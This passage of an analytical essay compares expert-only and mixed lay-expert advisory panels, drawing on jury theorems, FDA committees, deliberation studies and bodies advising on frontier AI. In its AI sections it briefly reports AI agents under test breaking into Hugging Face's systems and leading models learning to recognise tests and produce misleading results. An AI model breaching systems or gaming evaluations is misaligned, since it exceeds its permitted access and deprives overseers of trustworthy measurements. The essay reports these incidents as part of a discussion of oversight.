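Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n, so each term is the chance that exactly k members are right. On a panel of nine whose members are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly five are right is 17.2%. It is 26.7% for six, the same for seven, 15.6% for eight and 4.0% for all nine. Adding these gives the chance that a majority is right, which is about 90%, compared with 70% for any single member.

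The effect reverses when p is below one half. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of a nine-member panel is right about 27% of the time, and a larger panel would do worse.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes results of this kind as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make correct decisions. With enough voters, the theorem favours laypeople. About 165 independent laypeople who are each right 55% of the time would match the nine experts, which supports holding a referendum more than it supports putting two residents on a committee.

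### A mistake that every expert shares

Members of a real panel are rarely independent, because they have often studied the same subject and read the same papers. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the premise of independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem from more defensible assumptions, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. In a handbook chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, they argue that independence and competence are in tension. The training that makes experts good at a subject can also lead them all to the same error.

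Suppose that in 20% of cases the nine experts share a mistaken assumption that makes all of them wrong. In the other 80% they vote as before, and the panel is right in 90% of those, or about 72% of all cases. Adding more experts with the same training could not raise that figure above 80%.

Adding two lay members who know nothing about the subject and are right half the time gives the panel 11 votes, with six needed for a majority. The lay votes matter only when the experts split five to four. Two wrong lay votes then overturn a correct expert majority, and two right ones overturn a mistaken one. Each expert is more often right than wrong, so narrow correct majorities are more common than narrow mistaken ones, and the panel's accuracy in ordinary cases falls from 90% to about 88%.

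Lay members might still notice the assumption and ask about it. The table is based on the premise that once someone exposes the assumption, the experts drop it and the panel becomes as accurate as in an ordinary case.

| Panel | Accuracy with no shared mistake | Accuracy with a shared mistake in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nine experts | 90% | 72% |
| Eleven experts | 92% | 74% |
| Nine experts and two lay members who never expose the mistake | 88% | 70% |
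| Nine experts and two lay members who expose it half the time | 88% | 79% |

The lay members improve on the panel of nine if they expose the shared assumption in more than about 11% of the cases where it exists. That threshold seems low. The Nantucket resident noticed an effect of tick-resistant mice that the scientists had missed, so lay people can do this, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

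The lay members would also have to expose the assumption more often if their two seats could have gone to more experts. For the mixed panel to outperform eleven experts, they would have to expose it about 21% of the time. Two specialists from a different field might expose it just as often, and they would probably vote correctly more often than chance.

Lay members can also raise false alarms, talking the experts out of a correct assumption and making the panel wrong. Because ordinary cases are four times as common as cases with a mistake to expose, each percentage point of false alarms in ordinary cases raises the share of mistakes they must expose by four points. If they raise false alarms in 5% of ordinary cases, that share rises from 11% to about 31%. A panel could avoid the harm from uninformed votes by letting lay members question witnesses but not vote, though experts may find it easier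 to ignore someone without a vote.

All these percentages are invented, and the model leaves a lot out. In it, members learn from one another only when somebody exposes the mistake, the experts are all equally able, and a confident member has no more influence than a shy one. The model also omits who chooses the question, although agendas set by others limited both the Cambridge residents and the scientists at Asilomar. It doesn't cover whether anyone outside the panel accepts the answer.

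### Does diversity beat ability?

Many problems require searching for good ideas more than voting. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this search with simulated problem-solvers, or agents. There are 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value, and each agent looks for the highest value using its own rule of three numbers. An agent with the rule 3, 7, 10 checks the points 3, 7 and 10 places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. Agents in a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none of them can find a higher value.

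In Hong and Page's simulations, teams of randomly chosen agents did slightly better than teams of the agents who had scored highest alone. The best individuals tended to use similar rules, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also proved a theorem with a similar conclusion, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed" and a misuse of mathematics. One weakness is that the theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions, which guarantee that somebody in the pool can improve on any answer short of the best. A large enough random team will include all the useful rules and cannot get stuck, while the top performers from a huge pool are nearly identical. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated and analysed the simulations,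 and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models give no reliable evidence of when.

Ability in the simulations also differs from expertise. Because the values on the circle are random, an agent's success on one circle doesn't help it on another, whereas a virologist who understands one virus knows a good deal about others. Every simulated agent can also recognise a better answer. Experts on a real panel may fail to see that a layperson's suggestion is an improvement, or may be right to think that it isn't.

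Even if the result holds, it supports including a variety of competent problem-solvers. It would have been a good reason to invite ecologists and more infectious-disease specialists to Asilomar in 1975. The case for inviting people with no relevant knowledge is much weaker, although people without credentials may have relevant knowledge.

A forecasting contest offers a small real-world test of whether a group's size can make up for its members' lack of ability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI forecasting programs with a team of ten professional human forecasters, on a scale where zero is a draw. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, practically level with the humans, while a team of all 274 programs scored −12.08. Many of the programs probably shared the same weaknesses, so the other 264 added more error than useful information. Panels of people might behave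 differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that every extra perspective helps.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

Condorcet's theorem treats all wrong answers as equally bad. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot do the same. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

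Suppose a panel has to classify a microbe as safe or dangerous, and all its members think there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous. If false reassurance is as bad as a false alarm, they should call a microbe dangerous only when that chance is above 50%, so they should call this one safe. If false reassurance is nine times worse, the cut-off falls to 10% and they should call it dangerous. Two panels with the same knowledge of microbiology can therefore give opposite advice if they weigh the two errors differently, and learning more microbiology would not resolve the difference.

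The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report the 20% and let somebody else decide. Rudner had already pointed out that settling on 20% is itself a decision that the evidence for that figure is good enough. From 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier steps of research. In one of Douglas's examples, pathologists on three occasions examined the same liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone who fears missing a poison more than causing needless regulation will be more likely to count a borderline slide as showing a tumour.

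The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans would base participation in technical judgements on expertise, but they define expertise more broadly than most scientists do. Their scheme, as Evans and Plows explain, distinguishes people who can contribute to a field, people who can discuss it intelligently with contributors, and people who know nothing about it. The usual examples of laypeople correcting experts are the activists who challenged the testing of AIDS treatments and the sheep farmers who challenged official scientists. Evans and Plows regard both groups as unrecognised experts who therefore belong on a technical panel. They argue that these cases do not show that adding public opinion would improve the panel's decisions.

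They do credit most ordinary citizens with the ability to spot an inconsistency, a vested interest or an offer that sounds too good to be true. Local experience can sharpen this ability, as it did for people who lived near the Sellafield nuclear site in England and compared official assurances with the accidents and alarms they remembered.

Collins and Evans are persuasive on questions such as how toxic a chemical is, because a vote by people who don't know would only add noise. They deal less well with Douglas's point, since if value judgements occur in the middle of the technical work, keeping citizens out of it leaves those judgements to the experts. A government can limit the problem by setting the most important cut-off in advance, as criminal law does with its standard of proof, which the Cambridge residents borrowed. Nobody can do this for every borderline slide, so the experts would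 have to disclose which way they leaned when in doubt, and a lay member can ask them about that without any training.

### How representatives vote on American drug panels

The panels that advise the FDA on new drugs allow a more direct comparison. Most of their members are scientists and doctors, but by law they also include a consumer representative, and since 1991 the agency has appointed patient representatives too. The panels are influential, and the FDA's action matched their recommendation in 262 of 298 cases (88%) between 2010 and 2021, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025).

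*FDA Advisory Committees* (Zuckerman, 2006) examined 866 votes on 89 drugs and medical devices by 11 randomly selected panels from 1998 to 2005. The panels recommended approval for 79% of the products. Voting patterns did not differ between members with clinical, scientific and consumer perspectives. This finding is more credible because the study came from an advocacy group that wanted stricter panels and might have been expected to prefer evidence that consumer members were tougher.

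The votes left little room for a difference to appear, however. The panels were unanimous on 66% of the drugs and 75% of the devices they recommended. Members described pressure to conform, and some voted for approval after strongly criticising the evidence. They also voted one after another in those years, so many heard their colleagues' votes before casting their own. The panels switched to simultaneous voting in 2007, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. Zuckerman's figures are therefore better evidence of how lay members behave under pressure than of what they would think on their own.

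Later studies have not properly tested the effect of patient and consumer representatives. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, covered 34 committee votes on digestive-disease drugs between 1998 and 2018. Members with and without medical degrees voted in almost the same way. But patient and consumer representatives cast only 55 of the 476 individual votes, and the researchers did not analyse them separately. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, a larger study, acknowledges that it did not account for the effect of non-expert voters.

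A clearer difference appeared among experts of different kinds. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, analysed 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. Members who were neither physicians nor statisticians had about 2.4 times the physicians' odds of voting against a device rather than for it. If a physician had a 20% chance of voting against a device, one of these members would have about a 37% chance. They included engineers, epidemiologists, pharmacists and bioethicists, all appointed for their expertise. A wider range of professions therefore seems to produce more dissent, though the study could not show whether the dissenters were right. Members from these other professions also spoke about 200 fewer words per meeting than physicians did, which suggests that a chairman who wants to hear an unusual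 view may have to ask for it.

### Whom the representatives represent

Patient and consumer representatives have interests of their own. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting.

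Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure whether the ties affected votes, but some ties do appear to affect the votes of panel members in general. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes from 1997 to 2011 and found that members with a financial interest only in the drug's maker had about one and a half times the usual odds of voting in its favour. Khan and colleagues found no such link on the digestive-disease panel, where conflicts became rarer over the years. An advocacy group's funding is a less direct interest than a member's own shares, but a representative who runs the group may depend on that funding for a salary.

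Consumer seats are also hard to fill. The FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Roster* (2025) lists the consumer seat on the cancer drug panel as vacant. Public interest groups have complained to the agency that many consumer seats are empty or belong to people with ties to universities, industry or patient groups, according to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*.

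Members of the public can speak at FDA drug advisory meetings without joining the panel, but those who do are far from representative. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences, conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* describes a study of 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings, in which 82% supported approval. Among patients and relatives who had experience of the drug, the figure was 99%, the Harvard Gazette reports. Patients killed by a drug cannot testify, and those it did not help have less reason to travel to a hearing. Their absence matters because patients' stories can sway committee members. In *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals*, a member of an English health guidance committee admitted that it was hard "to stay neutral" after hearing them.

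### What discussion does to opinions

Discussion can make a group's members more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie divided about 60 people in Colorado into ten small groups. Each group came either from Boulder, a liberal city, or from Colorado Springs, a conservative one. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and members of the same group agreed with one another more.

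The experiment gives good reason to worry about panels of like-minded scientists, but it supports mixing opinions rather than mixing scientists with laypeople. Ten biologists and ten laypeople who all like a technology could reinforce one another's enthusiasm just as much. The Australian organisers used a better remedy when they balanced their genome editing jury by opinion.

Groups with more varied members and trained moderators seem to avoid the problem. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood and colleagues studied small-group discussions from 21 "deliberative polls" and found no regular drift towards extremes. In these polls, a random sample of people read balanced briefings, question experts and then answer a survey privately. For *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues brought more than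 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five divisive issues. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together compared with a control group, which makes it hard to attribute the change to events in the news. Fishkin invented deliberative polling, however, and has an interest in its success.

These experiments show that lay groups can discuss a divisive question without splitting into camps, but they cannot show that the groups judge it well, because people can move closer together without getting closer to the truth. In the UK embryo editing jury, for example, support for changing the law rose late, but nobody could check the jurors' new opinion against a right answer.

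### Do governments and the public take notice?

Governments often appear to follow the recommendations of citizens' juries and similar bodies. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) collected 289 cases. Among the minority that had data on outcomes, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% and none in 11%. Those cases may be unrepresentative, because authorities that ignored recommendations had little reason to keep records.

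A high adoption rate may also mean that the recommendations were modest. In *Cherry-Picking Participation* (2018), Joan Font, Graham Smith and colleagues traced 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spanish towns. Proposals were much more likely to be adopted if they were cheap, fitted existing policy and already had support inside the town hall. The FDA may have agreed with its panels 88% of the time partly because both were looking at the same data. Adoption and agreement rates therefore don't show how often advice changed an official's mind.

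Whether lay involvement makes the public more willing to accept a decision depends heavily on how the government responds to the advice. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere, in *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?* (2023), described different ways of reaching a decision to 3,102 people in Belgium. Compared with a decision by politicians alone, support for the political system was higher when the government adopted all of a citizens' panel's recommendations and lower when it ignored them. The experiment did not test panels of scientists, so it does not show whether a citizens' panel would do better than one.

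A panel's composition can by itself affect whether people accept its decisions. In *All Male Panels?* (2019), Amanda Clayton, Diana O'Brien and Jennifer Piscopo showed Americans fictional decisions by committees that were either all male or half female. People had more confidence in the balanced committees, even when the decision went against women's interests. Lay members might have a similar effect, in which case an official could use them to make a bad decision look better.

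These effects are probably small compared with the effect of people's opinions of the decision itself. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), by Peter Esaiasson, Mikael Persson and colleagues, reports a large number of experiments. Fair procedures made people more likely to accept a decision, but liking the result had by far the strongest influence. Somebody who believes that an embryo is a person is unlikely to accept embryo research because a citizens' jury approved it.

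### Who foresaw the pace of AI?

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked, so we can compare experts with non-experts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

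Some forecasts missed by a wide margin. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize, and by Todd's account AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Todd had been more bullish than most, but had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a famous problem by the end of 2027. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed that by July.

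The ranking supports the usual case for expertise, since people who knew the field came closer than people who were only good at forecasting. But almost all the groups were wrong in the same direction, so their errors were not independent and did not average out. Consulting more experts of the same kind would not have helped much, and adding the public would have made the average worse. Todd's own early forecasts were too slow partly because it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue.

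The company leaders had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, and a strict rule against conflicts of interest would have excluded them even though their forecasts came closest. Coming closest does not make them reliable, because the same optimism would have looked like salesmanship if progress had slowed. Nearly all the forecasts also depended on how fast AI would improve, so they amount to fewer independent tests than there are forecasts. Most forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

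## What does the record imply for bodies that advise on frontier AI?

Almost every group that forecast AI progress underestimated it, so advisers on frontier AI will often rely on outdated estimates. Governments have mostly chosen specialists as advisers. Companies and universities have asked ordinary people for their views on AI several times, but nobody was required to act on the answers.

### The UN's 40 experts

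In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI every year. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 19 women and 21 men for their expertise in AI and related fields, with no more than two from any country. They come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community, and some specialise in policy or ethics. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Ressa is an expert on press freedom and disinformation, so the panel is still expert-only even though its members have a broad range of backgrounds.

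The UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). The panel cannot make rules, so it depends on governments to use its work. The United States is the government best placed to do so, with 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers by the panel's figures, but it rejected the panel before the panel had given any advice. Choosing different members would probably not have changed that, because the United States mainly objected to the UN taking up the subject at all.

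The UN Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and published its first findings on 1 July. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The report also lists questions the panel cannot yet answer, including whether existing AI rules work. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

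The panel's next publication showed how quickly experts can respond to an event. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI had released a brief on the breach by 21 September, according to its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). But such quick briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

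### Do the panel's priorities reflect its members?

A week after the July report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk and said much less about the harms of existing systems. They wrote that these emphases "mirror the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its topics, but they did not doubt anyone's integrity. Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

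The evidence for the charge is mixed. The panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose first author is Bengio, on the evidence dilemma. The panel's September brief was about people losing control of AI, which Bengio has warned about for years, but it followed a real incident. The July report covers seven areas, including jobs, human rights and child safety, and its executive summary gives one paragraph to catastrophic outcomes while returning repeatedly to unequal access. Outsiders could judge the charge much better if the panel published the topics it had considered and rejected.

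Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies, which raises a separate worry about commercial interests. Members must disclose their interests, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual members' declarations in the July report. They want the panel to publish those declarations, its methods and its members' disagreements, and to make members with a conflict of interest stand aside. None of their five proposals would add a lay member.

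Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a possible blind spot in the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", which leaves out the people who design and train them. Elsewhere in the report, the panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Salvaggio, an artist and researcher, questioned an assumption that 40 experts had let through. Salvaggio could do this from outside the panel because the report was published, but a public draft would have made it possible to object before the wording was final.

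### Other advisers

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition under Bengio. Because he helps lead both projects, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

The European Union has separate advisory bodies for experts and interest groups, and neither is designed for ordinary citizens. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts, who concentrate on general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission chose the Advisory Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications, and they come from civil society, universities and industry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the forum elected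 one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views. The forum is a mixed body because some of its members represent interests, but the Commission also expects technical expertise from them.

The Scientific Panel's members must publish declarations of interests (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). This puts it ahead of the UN panel on this point, but it was slow to start. The Commission invited applications in June 2025, and the experts first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

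Lay and affected members are just as rare elsewhere. Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which advises on the government's own use of AI, consists of "independent experts" from civil society, universities, industry and the public sector, according to GDS (2026). A small team at Anthropic wrote the "constitution" that the company published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models. Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the team consulted a few outside experts and the model itself.

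### Asking the public

Anthropic had tried a more open method in 2023. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. This model gave less biased answers than the standard one in some areas. The experiment suggests that public input can improve a model as well as make its rules more acceptable, but Anthropic did not use the method for its 2026 constitution.

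OpenAI did more to use the answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and, after internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

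The 80% figure offers limited reassurance, partly because the ranking model had already learned from data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. The participants did not review the Model Spec, discuss their choices with one another or see the final proposals. OpenAI also says it was less likely to adopt changes to its more fundamental rules. The participants therefore influenced some details, but the company kept control of the questions, the interpretation and the result.

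In 2022 Meta, which owns Facebook, organised online discussions about bullying in virtual reality among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. It later held two smaller forums on AI chatbots, each with more than 1,000 people. Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, regards all these exercises as proof that large-scale consultation works and complains that the companies have not followed through. The exercises do prove that a company can organise a large consultation, but we don't know whether one would accept a recommendation that was expensive to carry out, because none had promised to.

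Public institutions have not committed to following citizens' recommendations either. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents made 20 proposals about AI, emphasising privacy, transparency and human control. The university that organised the assembly offers the proposals to policymakers as a "compass", according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. It had to repeat the recommendation in its second, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens to deliberate as part of the UN's intergovernmental talks on AI.

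### Measuring what a model can do

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. One was a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed it almost at once and concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the American encryption standards. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. Three days after Anthropic's announcement, the US standards agency said it had also assessed the results and still had confidence in its standards.

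A lay member would have added nothing to the main finding. The question had a right answer, the papers were public, and software had checked the proofs. The recombinant DNA record fairly strongly supports leaving such questions to specialists, because specialists at Falmouth corrected an overestimate of danger made by both the Asilomar scientists and the Cambridge residents. It also shows that the specialists have to come from the right field, since molecular biologists could not judge how epidemics spread. A panel of machine-learning researchers would likewise have been unable to judge the lattice attack.

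Measuring the AI itself is harder. The UN Scientific Panel on AI warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and can produce misleading results, a problem that scientists studying gut bacteria did not face. Much of the available data also comes from the developers, and Tucker and colleagues criticise the panel for relying on such figures after warning about them. Laypeople could not correct either problem, and independent testers with full access to the models would help much more.

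People without technical training do have relevant knowledge about how a system performs in their own lives. The UN panel gives the example of a machine translation for patients into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which intravenous antibiotics became intravenous insecticides. Any Tigrinya speaker could have caught the mistake, just as Kenyan residents could have warned planners about white bed nets.

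### Judging whether a risk is acceptable

In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

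Readers therefore have to trust METR about the most important evidence, just as outsiders had to decide whether to believe Osterholm or the NIH about the classified bird flu briefing. METR could at least tell readers which conclusion the hidden evidence supported, so a published review is valuable even when the data stay secret.

But METR cannot use its expertise to settle how low a risk has to be. Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An investor in the company or a patient who hopes the model will find a cure might accept that chance, while someone who expects no benefit might refuse. A company that sets its own standard chooses how much risk other people bear for its product.

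The Cambridge residents understood the evidence well enough to reach a judgement that people on both sides respected. When Britain approved mitochondrial donation, scientists assessed the safety and Parliament decided whether to accept the remaining risk. These cases are good evidence that non-specialists can make such judgements when they have time, competent witnesses and a narrow question, but much weaker evidence that the judgements will be better than those of experts alone. The Cambridge residents asked for more caution than the risk turned out to justify, and a panel on AI could also ask for too much caution, or too little.

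### Setting a pause or a threshold

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had urged the US government to back an international slowdown.

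The biologists' pause of 1974 is weak evidence that AI companies could pause their own work, though it is the obvious precedent. It was narrow and short, and few of the biologists had investors, although they did have rivals. An AI company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI companies, and the American and Chinese governments, to hunters after a stag. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat well, but if one leaves to catch a hare, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Each hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that another will. If the AI race is like this, each side would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. That assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators engaged by the companies, using the companies' own definitions of danger, cannot reassure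 a rival. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity.

They are right about the evaluators, but the assembly fits only part of the problem. A rival mostly wants to know whether someone is secretly training a larger model, and inspectors would have to find that out because randomly chosen citizens can't. An assembly could propose a limit that no company or government had written in its own favour. Even then, some companies might prefer to race whatever the others did, and reassurance would not stop them. The planned global assembly on genome editing, which apparently never met, also suggests that an assembly would be difficult to organise.

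Britain's 14-day rule is a better guide to what a limit should look like, because an inspector can count days. The EU's AI Act also sets a countable limit, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But while embryos will always reach much the same stage by day 14, better methods let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computing, so a fixed number will become a less accurate marker of danger. An AI threshold therefore needs a set date for revision, though that may not be enough. The NIH's 1976 guidelines called for a review at least once a year, yet the NIH did not substantially relax them until December 1978.

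### Sharing the benefits

The earlier panels provide the least evidence about who should benefit. The Cambridge residents did not ask who would profit from genetic engineering, and the panel that reviewed Britain's balloon experiment had no criterion for patents. Non-specialists did raise the subject when they had the chance. Participants in the balloon dialogue distrusted commercial interests, and the British patients wanted embryo editing to be available only through the public health service. This is modest evidence that affected people would put the distribution of benefits on an AI panel's agenda, but it does not show that any benefits would be distributed as a result.

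Experts can advise on how to spread AI's benefits. In November 2026 the UN panel published a brief on what countries need for this. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that a country does not have to build frontier models to benefit from AI, because narrower systems have already brought documented benefits in health and farming. The panel also reported that countries can use tests developed with native speakers to check how well a system works in their own languages.

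Who should own AI companies or receive their profits is a political question. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes a Global AI Assembly, public ownership stakes in powerful AI companies and democratic control over how their wealth is shared. A citizens' assembly could recommend all of this, but only legislatures can tax a company or buy its shares. Without a legislature's backing, an assembly would therefore have even less effect on ownership and profits than on safety.

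### Where the comparison breaks down

AI changes much faster than the older technologies did. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years over each assessment, and in six years the length would grow more than a thousandfold. Technical advice on AI therefore needs constant updating. Opinions about how much risk is tolerable probably change more slowly, so a citizens' jury that spends four months on that question is not necessarily too late.

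The NIH could enforce its guidelines because laboratories needed its money, but private firms build most frontier models, and they do not depend on research grants. A panel that a company appoints has only the power the company gives it. Governments can still intervene, as when a US directive in June 2026 made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted the directive at their own discretion, without any process set out in law.

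Three proposals in Congress would provide such a process. As Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, and another would put government evaluators inside the companies. None is law yet, so it is not settled who would advise the regulator. If the regulator set up an outside committee, federal law would normally require its membership to be "fairly balanced". That wording would allow a panel made up only of experts with different views, so if Congress wants laypeople or affected workers to have seats, it should say so in the law.

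A frontier model also has no release site. Residents can object to a data centre, but a model trained elsewhere will still reach them, so no town could have the kind of veto that Esvelt promised Nantucket. Models with openly published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, resemble an unlimited gene drive because their makers cannot recall them. Agreement from one village or country is not enough to justify releasing either.

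Finally, AI affects almost everyone. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and many others will feel its effects on their work. For general questions, a random sample of citizens is therefore more suitable than seats for a particular community. Narrower questions still mainly concern identifiable groups, so a panel on companion chatbots for children should hear from parents and teenagers, just as a panel on embryo editing should hear from patients.

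### Three designs

The case for an expert-only body is strongest when the work is urgent and technical. The cryptographers could follow the proofs, and the UN panel could assess the Hugging Face breach within months. The need for secrecy adds little to this case, since laypeople can hold clearances too. The main objection is that experts who share a background also choose which dangers to study and how much risk to accept. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates, so a panel may do better to hear them as witnesses than to give them votes.

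A mixed panel makes most sense for one well-defined use of AI with an obvious group of affected people. Lay members of a mixed panel hear the argument while the experts are still making it, and can question an assumption before it reaches the final report. That worked in Cambridge, where the residents had months to consider one question. It would be harder on a panel of 40 that covers everything from computer chips to child safety, where two or three laypeople would spend most meetings listening. Patient and consumer representatives on American drug panels mostly voted with the other members. If companies showed the panel their secrets, representatives of workers or users would face the same choice as the British union nominees, who had to keep what they heard confidential or not take part.

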